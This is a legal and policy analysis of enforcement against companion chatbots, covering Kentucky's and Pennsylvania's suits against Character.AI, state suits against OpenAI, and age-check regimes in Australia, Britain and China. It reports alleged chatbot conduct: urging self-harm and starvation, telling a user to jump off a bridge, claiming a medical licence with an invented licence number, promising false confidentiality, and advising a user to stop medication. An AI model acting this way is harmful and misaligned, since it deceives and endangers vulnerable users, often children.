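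In Count II, Kentucky alleges that the company unfairly collected and exploited children's data. It says the company let children under 13 use the service without a parent's consent, got them to share their feelings through simulated friendship, and used the conversations to train its model and earn subscription revenue. To win on this count, Kentucky must show that the conduct was "unconscionable." The company will probably reply that it barred children under 13 and did not know which users had lied about their age. But Kentucky also alleges that the company tracked how many users had said they were under 13.

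Count III relies on Kentucky's new consumer privacy statute, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a week before the state sued. Under this count, Kentucky asks only for an injunction and a declaration that the company would break the law if it continued. The statute gives companies 30 days to correct a violation after a warning, which probably explains why the state did not ask for penalties under it.

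Count IV is the weakest. It combines the state constitution with two statutes, one on notifying people of data breaches and the other on cloud companies that handle school pupils' data. The state has not publicly alleged a breach or a contract with a school. In Count V, Kentucky claims unjust enrichment and seeks the money the company made from minors' subscriptions and data. Judge Conway allowed a similar claim to proceed in *Garcia*.

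Kentucky has a more direct argument against the founders than the one Garcia's lawyers first used. It alleges that Shazeer and De Freitas personally coded and designed much of the model and directed the staff, and it quotes Shazeer as wanting to "launch as fast as we can". But the complaint has drafting mistakes that the founders' lawyers can easily attack. It alleges that Google decided not to release its LaMDA chatbot after a controversy in June 2022, and that the founders then left to start their company despite knowing this, but elsewhere it dates the company's founding to 2021. The founders could still have known of the risks before they released Character.AI in September 2022, which is what matters for the claim. The complaint also attributes the injuries to "Shazeer's personal decisions" in a paragraph meant to establish the court's jurisdiction over De Freitas.

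### What the unredacted complaint added

Kentucky had blacked out many passages in January because of its confidentiality agreement with the company. Attorney General Russell Coleman filed the full text on 7 October 2026. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes several examples that the state dates to 2025. In one, a chatbot called a user who was unhappy with their appearance "ugly as hell" and recommended starving for a week or two. In another, a chatbot encouraged a user who was considering self-harm to go through with it.

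The most valuable new passage for the state concerns an email to the company's help centre in March 2025. A user reported that a chatbot had mocked them as a mentally ill child and told them to throw themselves off a bridge. The help centre sent an automated reply promising to look into it. The email reached the company before Anand's safety statements later that year, which helps to show that the company misled people wilfully, as Kentucky must prove to get penalties. It would help much more if documents showed that someone senior had read the report.

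The chats are limited as evidence because it is unclear who produced them or how. Some may come from people testing the app, and Kentucky gives the ages of only some users, though it alleges that at least some were children.

Character.AI did not immediately respond to Horwitz, but it has previously said that it prioritises users' safety. Google's spokesman said the company had played no role in developing Character.AI's products. Kentucky has not sued Google, so that denial matters more to families who might sue it.

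Character Technologies entered Chapter 11 five days after the unredacted filing, but the timing is weak evidence that the filing caused the bankruptcy. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports significant revenue struggles as well as the lawsuits over minors' deaths. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) found neither an answer to the complaint nor a ruling on it. Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits, but an exception for government enforcement would let Kentucky pursue its injunction and have a court set the amount of a penalty, though the state could not collect the money outside the bankruptcy. The founders are not bankrupt, so the case against them can generally continue.

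### How large could the penalty be?

Kentucky asks for $2,000 for each wilful violation. The total depends on the number of violations, which the state has not made public. A paragraph that appears to give the number of accounts was blacked out in January. In the next paragraph, the state argues only that the company's national accounts "necessarily include" Kentucky residents, so the hidden figures may not be specific to the state.

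Hong counted 2.1 million registered minors' accounts nationally. Kentucky has about 4.6 million of the country's 340 million people, or 1.35%, so if minors' accounts are spread evenly across the population, about 28,350 are in Kentucky. At $2,000 per account, the penalty would be roughly $56.7 million, or nearly 11 months of Character.AI's revenue at its highest monthly level.

The answer depends almost entirely on what a court counts as one violation.

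| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each safety claim that Kentucky lists | 6 | $12,000 |
| Each registered minor's account in Kentucky | about 28,350 | $56.7 million |
| Each account twice, for deception and for data collection | about 56,700 | $113.4 million |

A court might award far less than $56.7 million. The $2,000 is a maximum, and Kentucky includes the words "up to" when it describes the statute but omits them from its final request. The state must prove wilfulness, and the company may have made some claims before it had good reason to doubt them. Many of the accounts are probably dormant or duplicates, and some of their owners may never have seen a safety claim. A judge may also reduce a total that looks out of proportion to the wrong, since the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. In a South Carolina case over the marketing of the antipsychotic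 drug Risperdal, the trial judge reached $327 million by counting individual letters and sample boxes, but the state's highest court cut the total to $136 million in 2015.

The estimate could also be too low because it leaves out every child who registered with an adult's date of birth, but a larger theoretical penalty would make little difference to a bankrupt company.

An injunction may be worth more, because a company that violates one can owe up to $25,000 per violation under Kentucky law. If an operator broke an order on age checks for the same 28,350 accounts, the ceiling would be about $709 million. The case would also be much easier, since the state would only need to prove that the operator had disobeyed the order.

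### From letters to lawsuits

Kentucky had signed two warning letters before it sued. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to 12 named recipients after Meta's internal documents became public. According to the Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states*, those documents allowed Meta's AI assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". The letter ended by threatening that companies that knowingly harm children "will answer for it". The recipients included Chai, Nomi, Luka and Luka's product Replika, but not Character Technologies.

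The company was one of those addressed in the December 2025 letter from 42 attorneys general. They asked for safety testing, procedures for recalling a model, and clear warnings to consumers, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). They also asked for meetings, and for commitments by 16 January 2026. Kentucky sued the company on 8 January, eight days before that deadline.

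It is hard to attribute any product change to the letters. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors in October 2025, before the letter addressed to it was sent, though after an earlier one that was not addressed to it. OpenAI added principles for under-18s to its rules for ChatGPT in December, according to Bloomberg Government, but it may have planned them earlier. The letters probably matter more as evidence, because an operator that has received a detailed warning from 42 attorneys general will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know of the danger.

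Texas has relied more on investigation. In December 2024 Attorney General Ken Paxton opened inquiries into Character.AI and 14 other companies under the state's laws on children's online safety and data privacy. In August 2025 he opened another into Character.AI and Meta AI Studio. It concerned chatbots that posed as mental health services and chatbots that promised confidentiality even though their operators' terms allowed the operators to log and use the conversations. Such a privacy claim is among the easiest to prove, because the state needs only the chat and the terms of service. Neither inquiry appears to have led to a Texas suit against Character.AI. Several other states began investigating the company after Garcia sued, and the Illinois Attorney General says those investigations identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations.

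Utah sued over a chatbot before Kentucky did. In June 2025 it accused Snap of designing Snapchat to be addictive and of exposing children to drug dealers and sexual extortion. It also alleged that My AI, the chatbot inside the app, had advised minors on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana and on preparing for sex with an adult. Utah sued under both its consumer protection and privacy statutes, alleging that Snap did not properly tell users what it did with their data. The case appears to be unresolved, and a settlement could leave the chatbot allegations undecided because My AI is only one part of the case.

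Most of the state suits since then have been against OpenAI. Florida filed the first, in June 2026. On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in its own courts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Seven of the eight had signed at least one of the letters. Bot Mutiny also reports a Texas suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe. Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies over a chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist.

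The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of "pretending to be their fake friend". This is similar to the case against companion chatbots, although the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* emphasizes OpenAI's claims about safety. The states also make accusations about "cyberhacking agents", according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Those accusations have little to do with emotional dependence and may distract a jury from it.

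OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. It also said that states should make rules for the whole industry, not just for one company. OpenAI can use these measures to argue that its safety claims were true, at least after it introduced them. They are less useful for defending older conversations, and the states can ask why the company did not introduce them sooner.

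Because the eight states sued separately, each can rely on its own law and seek its own penalties, and OpenAI has to defend itself in eight cases. OpenAI could also win some of them, and if one court ruled early that ChatGPT's safety claims were puffery, OpenAI would cite that ruling in the other seven. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, whereas the letters were strongly bipartisan.

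### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It did not send orders to Luka, Glimpse AI or Chai, whose businesses depend much more on companionship than Alphabet's does.

More than a year later, the FTC does not appear to have published a report or announced a case based on the answers. That delay is not unusual. The commission questioned social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024, though its study of AI companies' partnerships with cloud providers took only about a year. It can still use what it learns in a later enforcement case, but families and states can't use the answers while they remain confidential.

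The FTC has been hesitant about this field before. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department, which does not appear to have filed the case. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, opposed the referral as an affront to the Constitution. He became chairman days later, and the FTC sent the September orders under him, so he evidently did not object to examining chatbots. Advocacy groups also asked the commission in January 2025 to investigate Replika.

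The states have so far done most of the enforcement. A state injunction normally protects only that state's residents, but an operator may find it simpler to change the product for everyone.

### What the Meta settlement suggests

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled with 52 attorneys general over claims that its social media platforms were addictive and harmful to children. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said the same day that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). The settlement is the best available measure of what a large coalition can obtain with these laws.

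Levy puts the settlement at $18 billion, while *Eight States Sue OpenAI* reports that states won $942 million from Meta with their consumer protection strategy. The figures are so far apart that they probably cover different payments.

| | If $18 billion | If $942 million |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Meta's 2025 revenue (about $200 billion) | 9% | 0.5% |
| Kentucky's portion, divided by population | $243 million | $12.7 million |
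| Same share of Character.AI's best month, annualised ($64 million) | $5.7 million | $0.3 million |

Even on the higher figure, a coalition that took the same share of Character.AI's revenue would collect less than $6 million for all 52 jurisdictions. That is a tenth of the maximum penalty estimated above for Kentucky alone. Consumer protection suits can bring in large sums from OpenAI, Google or Meta, but against a small companion company the states should therefore concentrate on getting an injunction.

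Coalition lawsuits also take time. The attorneys general sued Meta in October 2023 and settled almost three years later. If the cases against OpenAI take as long, they will end in the summer of 2029. A company can go bankrupt sooner than that, as Character Technologies did nine months after Kentucky sued it.

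## Acting against chatbots that claim to be therapists or doctors

States can also bring much smaller cases than the ones against Meta and OpenAI. Every US state requires a licence to practise medicine or psychology and generally forbids unlicensed people from presenting themselves as qualified. A state that sues under these laws has to prove that the defendant made the claim and had no licence. It does not have to prove that a patient was injured or that a user believed the claim. The leading case against a companion chatbot is Pennsylvania's 2026 suit over a Character.AI "psychiatrist".

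### Pennsylvania's suit

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of State, acting for the State Board of Medicine, sued Character Technologies in the state's Commonwealth Court. The department's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) has only 38 numbered paragraphs and describes a single conversation.

An investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account with his official email address, created a character for himself and searched for "psychiatry". He picked "Emilie" from many results. Its profile read, "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication would help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

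The chatbot also claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and registration in Britain. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by 17 April.

Pennsylvania relies on its Medical Practice Act, which is decades old, as Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* points out. The Act forbids anyone except a medical doctor to do any of these things:

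- practise medicine and surgery
- purport to practise them
- "hold forth" as authorised to practise by using a title such as "physician"
- hold forth as authorised in any other way.

Any one of the four is enough. Under the Act's express terms, the state does not have to show that anyone was injured. Judges normally have some discretion over whether to grant an injunction, but under the Act a court that finds a breach must grant one. The law firm Cooley (2026) concludes that the bar for proving a breach appears low.

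The state is seeking a court order to stop the unlawful practice of medicine. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration announced that it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. The state has not asked for money.

The weakest part of the suit is the wording of that order, because "stop practising medicine" does not tell the company what to change. The company could quickly delete Emilie, but users have created more than 18 million characters, by the state's count. A more useful order would require the company to keep false credentials out of character profiles and to make its model answer truthfully when a user asks whether a character has a licence. State investigators could check both by repeating the conversation with other characters.

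The court does not appear to have ruled. Character Technologies' bankruptcy should not stop the case, because the exception for government enforcement clearly covers a suit that seeks only an injunction. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of attorneys general listed conditions for any buyer of the company on 14 October, including the removal of characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys.

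### Who made the claim?

Pennsylvania can most easily prove what Emilie wrote and that Character Technologies has no medical licence. It is harder to prove that the company held itself out as a doctor, since none of its staff told the investigator anything. The state alleges that the company broke the Act by "allowing" a character to hold itself out as licensed. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) calls the company's responsibility for characters that users create a significant open question.

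Section 230 may protect the company from liability for the profile, which a user probably wrote, but it is much less likely to cover the licence number, which the company's own model generated.

In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and more than 20 other organisations sent a complaint about therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), to the FTC and to every state's attorney general and mental health licensing board. The Federation tested one chatbot whose instructions told it not to say it was licensed. It still claimed a North Carolina licence and gave a fake number, according to Slashdot's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior', Digital Rights Organizations Say*. An operator can hardly blame a character's creator for a claim that the creator tried to prevent. The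 test involved one chatbot and a 2025 model, so a state should repeat it on the current version before relying on it.

The company could also argue that the First Amendment protects false claims. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat every lie as unprotected. But the justices distinguished that law from laws against fraud and impersonating officials. Falsely claiming to have a medical licence is closer to what those laws prohibit, because it encourages a sick person to act on the chatbot's advice.

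### Does a disclaimer cure the claim?

Character Technologies says in its public defence, quoted in NPR's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026), that its characters are fictional and that users know it. According to the company, prominent disclaimers in every chat say that the character is not a real person and that users should treat everything it says as fiction. Other disclaimers warn users not to rely on characters for professional advice.

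This defence is stronger than it may look. An actor who plays a surgeon is not practising medicine, and nobody prosecutes novelists for inventing doctors. The company can fairly call the conversation a scene with two roles, because the investigator chose a character whose profile cast him as her patient and created his own character for the conversation.

It is difficult to defend the chatbot, Emilie, as fiction because it stayed in character when the investigator asked a factual question. The investigator described symptoms, and Emilie gave a licence number for the investigator's home state. Alston & Bird expects the defence to struggle because Emilie's claims were so specific.

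How much a disclaimer helps also depends on the legal claim. In a private suit for misrepresentation, the plaintiff usually must have relied on the false statement, and a clear warning can make that reliance unreasonable. The Pennsylvania statute does not mention reliance, so a disclaimer can matter there only as evidence that the chatbot was not really holding itself out as a doctor. Under consumer protection law, a court looks at the overall impression, and the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception says that a routine disclaimer may not correct a misleading message.

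Disclaimers may help the state by showing that a company knew the law, according to Cooley, which advises operators to enforce limits through moderation and the model itself. The Federation made a similar point about terms of service. Character.AI and Meta both say they prohibit characters that purport to give advice in regulated fields, yet TechSpot reported that a Character.AI character called "Therapist: I'm a licensed CBT therapist" had exchanged 46 million messages.

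Courts should be careful about counting an operator's warnings against it, because that gives operators a reason to remove them. It is fairer to ask whether the operator could easily have prevented the chatbot's claim. The operator could have done so with the CBT therapist, since searching character names for "licensed" would have found it.

Some of the therapist characters also promised confidentiality, according to Sherwood News' *Meta and Character.AI's “therapist bots” are practicing without a license*. A general disclaimer does not correct this false claim, because a user who understands that the therapist is fictional may still believe that the conversation is private. Texas is investigating such promises, and Kentucky's complaint also covers therapist characters. Both states rely on consumer protection law.

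The American Psychological Association, the main professional body for US psychologists, also urged the FTC in early 2025 to investigate chatbots that pose as therapists.

### Laws that address the point directly

Several states now have rules specific to AI and mental health, so their enforcers do not have to apply older licensing laws to chatbots. In November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Rhode Island's law does not take effect until January 2027 (DHInsights, 2026).

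| Law | What it forbids | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, AB 406 | AI that provides mental health care, or that its provider presents as able to | Up to $15,000 per violation | In force since July 2025 |
| Illinois, HB 1806 | Offering or advertising AI therapy without a licensed professional | Up to $10,000 per violation | In force since August 2025 |
| Tennessee, SB 1580 | Presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 per violation | In force since July 2026 |
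| New York, S7263A | Chatbots that act as licensed professionals | Up to $15,000 per day | Passed by the Senate in May 2026, not law |

Tennessee's law is the narrowest. It does not ban mental health chatbots, and it passed both chambers unanimously, according to *Tennessee Bans AI Mental Health Chatbots*. According to The Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, it forbids developers and deployers to advertise or represent that a system can act as a professional. The law may not cover claims that a model invents, because an operator could reply that it made no such representation itself. Nevada's law addresses this by also forbidding providers to knowingly program a system to call itself a therapist or doctor. To prove knowledge, a state would probably have to show that the operator had received complaints or test results about false credentials and had not changed the model.

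Illinois restricts the use of AI in therapy as well as claims that a chatbot is a therapist. Licensed therapists there may use AI for administrative work but not to communicate with clients or make treatment decisions, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), Maine treats AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice. This brings it under ordinary consumer protection enforcement. Vermont allows AI mental health services in studies that an ethics board has approved.

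New York's bill is the only one in the table that targets the use of disclaimers as a defence. According to Dechert, operators could not escape liability by telling users that the chatbot is not human. The Senate removed a provision that would have let injured users sue, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Penalties of $15,000 a day would total about $5.5 million over a full year of violations, slightly more than Character.AI's revenue in its best month. The bill does not appear to have passed the Assembly, and it will lapse if it does not pass there by the end of 2026.

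Even if the clause on disclaimers passes, it would cover only a notice that the chatbot is not human. Character.AI's notices also say that its characters are fictional and warn users not to rely on them for professional advice, so the company could argue that those warnings are still a defence. A drafter could close this gap by providing that no general notice excuses a specific false claim to hold a licence.

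Other legislators have focused on professional titles. Delaware now bars any "nonhuman entity" from using titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse", according to Cooley, and California has had a similar rule since January 2026. Representative Kevin Mullin's CHATBOT Act, which Congress has not passed, would ban companies from implying that a chatbot holds a licence in health care, law, accounting or finance. Alston & Bird reports that it would let both the FTC and affected individuals sue.

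Utah allows mental health chatbots to operate if they disclose that they are software and protect what users tell them. Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health* adds that the law bars advertisements targeted at users based on what they type, and gives a defence to companies that document how they developed their model and maintain a detailed safety policy. Under a separate law, Utah has given one mental health app, ElizaChat, regulatory flexibility in exchange for agreeing to certain terms.

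Utah's approach has some merit, because human therapy is expensive and a ban also removes carefully designed products. Some apps blocked users in states with bans, while others changed nothing and waited for legal clarity, according to The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025). People who lose access to a specialised app may well turn to a general chatbot, which many of these laws do not cover.

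### The same advice from a "friend"

Suppose a companion called Sam has a profile that reads "your oldest friend". A user with bipolar disorder writes that he feels much better, and Sam replies that he obviously doesn't need his lithium any more. Sam has not used a professional title or claimed a licence, so Pennsylvania could not use the parts of its Act that helped it against Emilie. Tennessee's law would not apply either. Yet the advice could kill him, and he may be more inclined to follow it because Sam is presented as a friend.

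In January 2026, the Consumer Federation of America and the US PIRG Education Fund evaluated five therapist characters on Character.AI. Several encouraged negative attitudes towards medical professionals and gave potentially harmful advice, according to the Federation's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026). Renaming all five as friends would have removed the false credentials but left the advice unchanged.

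A state could try to act against Sam by arguing that he practised medicine, which Pennsylvania defines broadly as an art whose objectives are curing disease and preserving health. But friends and relatives give health advice all the time, and no court would want to treat them as unlicensed doctors. The argument also faces a First Amendment problem, because in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a general category with less protection. Cooley suggests a workable distinction between a chatbot that gives general tips on stress and one that asks about symptoms, offers a diagnosis or recommends treatment. Sam's remark about lithium puts him in the second group.

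Illinois may have more success, because its law defines therapy to include services meant to improve a person's mental health. The law exempts self-help material that does not purport to offer therapy, so the result would depend heavily on the operator's marketing. Operators should now avoid statements in Illinois like Noam Shazeer's 2023 remark that Character.AI would help people who are lonely or depressed.

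Federal medical device law offers another route. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat a disease, and can infer that intention from how a product works and what it tells users. Under that approach, adding a disclaimer or calling the character a friend would not change a product's status. Cooley thinks the FDA already has the power to act against chatbots, though the agency had not used that power by June 2026.

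Private plaintiffs are already testing the advice theory against OpenAI. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a suit that accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that in October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication. Neither case depends on the chatbot claiming a false credential, so a win would help people whose chatbot posed as a friend. But these plaintiffs have to prove that the advice caused the injury, and the main advantage of a licensing case is that it doesn't require this proof.

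## Enforcing age checks and content rules: Britain, Australia, China and Brazil

Online safety regulators can also act without an injured user. A statute imposes a duty on a whole class of services, usually to keep children away from pornography and self-harm material, and a permanent authority checks compliance. The authority must show that the law covers the service, that the service can supply the restricted material, and that nothing effective stops a child from getting it. An official can establish much of this in an afternoon by opening an account with a false birthday, so an operator's best defence is often that the law does not cover its service.

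Australia has gone furthest in enforcing age checks and content rules. Britain is investigating one companion service, and Brazil's government has sent Meta a demand. China prosecuted two developers under an obscenity law that applies even when every user is an adult.

### What four companies told Australia's regulator

On 16 October 2025 the eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices asking the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI how they had protected children between July and September that year. A company that fails to answer such a notice risks penalties of up to A$825,000 a day, according to eSafety. All four answered, and eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* sets out what they disclosed.

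| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated | None dedicated |
| Directed users to help when they mentioned self-harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checked the models' replies for harmful material | All relevant models | All but one that a partner hosted | Some models | None |
| Australians aged 10 to 17 who had ever used it | 5% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
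| Later change in Australia | Age checks, no chat for under-18s | No free access | Promised further age checks | Withdrew |

None of the four companies had an effective age check. They relied on users to state their age or on the app store's age rating, but Apple enforced its ratings only if a parent had turned on parental controls. Chai did nothing about users it found to be under its minimum age. When Australians searched for certain companions, Chub AI advised them to use a VPN, software that disguises a user's location.

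These are the companies' own accounts, and eSafety did not test them. Chai said that it switched to a different model when a user mentioned self-harm, and that this model provided "resources and de-escalation", but eSafety still listed Chai among the companies that did not direct users to support. A family suing Chai would have reason to ask for the model's actual replies.

eSafety links several product changes to its questions, but the dates make some of the links doubtful. Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October, 15 days before the notices went out. Character.AI announced in the same month that it would end open-ended chat for minors, while it was also facing lawsuits in the United States. Chai told eSafety that it was not offering free access in Australia as of 8 March 2026, the day before new Australian rules took effect. That suggests that the rules mattered more to Chai than the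 questions did.

### The Australian codes

The rules that took effect on 9 March 2026 are industry codes that trade associations drafted and eSafety registered as enforceable law in September 2025. eSafety says it had complained that an earlier draft did not cover companion features inside messaging and social media services.

eSafety's *Relevant Electronic Services Online Safety Code* (2025), which covers services such as messaging, dating and gaming, requires an operator to assess the risk that its companion feature will generate each of five kinds of material: pornography, other highly explicit sexual material, self-harm material, high-impact violence, and instructions for violence. The operator must rate each risk as high, moderate or low. If the chatbot exists mainly to generate one kind, the risk for that kind is automatically high. The operator must also record its reasoning and consider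 how many Australian children use the feature each month.

A companion chatbot that can generate sexually explicit, self-harm or highly violent material must confirm that a user is an adult before providing it. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* says the operator can do this at login or when the user reaches the restricted material. eSafety says the operator can instead stop the chatbot from generating the material, and that companions must also provide crisis information.

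Because operators grade their own risk, an operator's first defence will be a low grade. eSafety can demand the reasoning behind that grade, so a careful assessment written before launch helps the operator much more than one written after the regulator asks for it. Luka had the same difficulty in Italy because its assessment of Replika was undated.

The codes mainly restrict content. If a character told a lonely 13-year-old every night that her friends don't deserve her, that would fit none of the five categories, and an operator could allow it without checking her age. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) compared the Australian rules with the laws of California and New York and with OpenAI's policies. They rated the Australian approach strong on "locks and blocks" and very strong on accountability, but thought it needed more measures against harmful relationships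 between users and chatbots.

On 28 October 2026 Australia's lower house amended a bill on a "digital duty of care" to cover chatbot conduct that simulates emotional intimacy and fosters a child's dependence in place of human relationships. Both elements are necessary, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) notes, so a chatbot that is only affectionate would not be covered. The amendment does not stop children from using chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

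Parliament passed the bill on 25 November. Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026) reports that the law allows fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue and lets people harmed by a breach take legal action. The Senate considered the bill after the lower house added the chatbot amendment, so the amendment's wording may differ in the final Act.

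### Which services Australia has acted against

Reuters examined 50 AI products shortly before the codes' March deadline and found that only nine had introduced or announced age checks, while 30 had taken no apparent steps, according to *Australia Turns Its AI Crackdown on the Gatekeepers* (2026). The other 11 planned to block Australians, AI CERTs reported. eSafety warned that it would also pursue app stores and search engines that lead people to noncompliant services.

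When an operator breaks a code, eSafety usually starts by directing it to comply by a set date. If the operator ignores the direction, eSafety can ask the Federal Court for a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety's *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2026) lists two failures, both concerning age checks for online pornography, and gives the company 30 days to comply.

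eSafety's first targets were not companions. In May 2026 it gave an Argentina-based "nudify" service, which makes fake nude images of real people, 14 days to protect children (eSafety (2026)). By late June three more such services had left Australia, and seven of the most popular were either offline or complying, according to MLex's *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says* (2026). Companies with no office in Australia did respond, though some did so by leaving. eSafety can also tell search engines to stop listing a service that holds out.

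An action dated 6 November in eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* may be the first under the new codes to involve a companion chatbot. eSafety withheld the company's name, but it cited a breach of clause 4.2(b), which requires an operator to assess the risks of an "AI companion chatbot feature" and applies only to services that have one. The company had also failed to give eSafety its risk profile when asked.

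eSafety says it withholds names so as not to advertise harmful services. This is sensible for a nudify website, but it makes the decisions less useful as precedents. Another operator cannot tell whether its own product resembles the one in the November case, and parents cannot find out whether their child uses it.

### Britain's gap for private chats

On 15 January 2026, Ofcom opened its only known investigation of a companion service, the character chatbot site joi.com, which is run by Novi Ltd. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports that the site had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including 100,000 to 300,000 in Britain.

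The Online Safety Act requires services that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age checks. If Ofcom concludes that Novi did not use them, it will issue a provisional decision, and the company can respond before Ofcom makes a final one. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) lists the case as open.

The case has lasted nearly 11 months, which is not unusually slow for Ofcom. It spent nine months on its case against the pornography site Fapello and more than a year on another, Xgroovy, which it also investigated for its answers to an information request. Ofcom can move faster once it has made a decision. In December 2025 it fined the pornography company AVS Group £1 million and gave it 72 hours to introduce effective checks or pay £1,000 a day (Newswav's *Porn company fined £1 million for age verification failures*). The daily penalties would take 1,000 days to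 equal the fine, so a profitable site might prefer to pay them.

A more serious weakness is that the Act does not cover every companion chatbot. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, it applies to services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornographic images, video or audio. A chatbot that talks privately to one person and does none of these things is not covered.

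Character.AI is probably covered, because its users publish characters for other people. Replika gives each user a private companion, so it is probably not covered unless it supplies pornography. Ofcom's description of the pornography duty does not mention text, so a private chatbot could write sexual messages to a 14-year-old without breaching that duty. In Australia, the same messages would fall within the codes, which cover text-based companions (eSafety, *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes*, 2025).

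Ofcom acknowledged these limits in January 2026 and said only the government and Parliament could change its powers. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had already singled out chatbots as a concern, according to Wiggin's *Online chatbots*. In February the government announced it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so those duties would help with chatbots that do it, but they would not by themselves require a private companion chatbot to check users' ages.

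### The Alien Chat convictions

Two people launched Alien Chat, a Chinese companion app that used a foreign language model, in 2023. Police detained them in April 2024. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted them of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced the developer to four years in prison and the operator to 18 months (Cao, 2026, *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI*).

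The app had 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid for it. Their fees came to more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000), according to HaystackID's *When AI becomes accomplice*. The court relied on a random sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and found obscene material in 3,618 of the chats, or 29% (The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026)). This is strong evidence that obscene replies were more than occasional among paying users, but weaker evidence about the 92,000 users who did not pay.

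The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the developers' appeal in January 2026 and adjourned the case to obtain expert opinions on the technology (Zhang, 2026, *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*). The appeal was still pending in April.

The appeal raises the question of whether a developer "produces" what a user elicits. The defence can argue that it does not, because the user asked for the scene, the model wrote it, and nobody at the company chose the words or saw them. The conversation also went to one person, whereas obscenity laws have traditionally dealt with people who make a film or a book and sell copies. If supplying a tool were enough to convict, the makers of any general model that a user persuaded to write erotica would risk prison.

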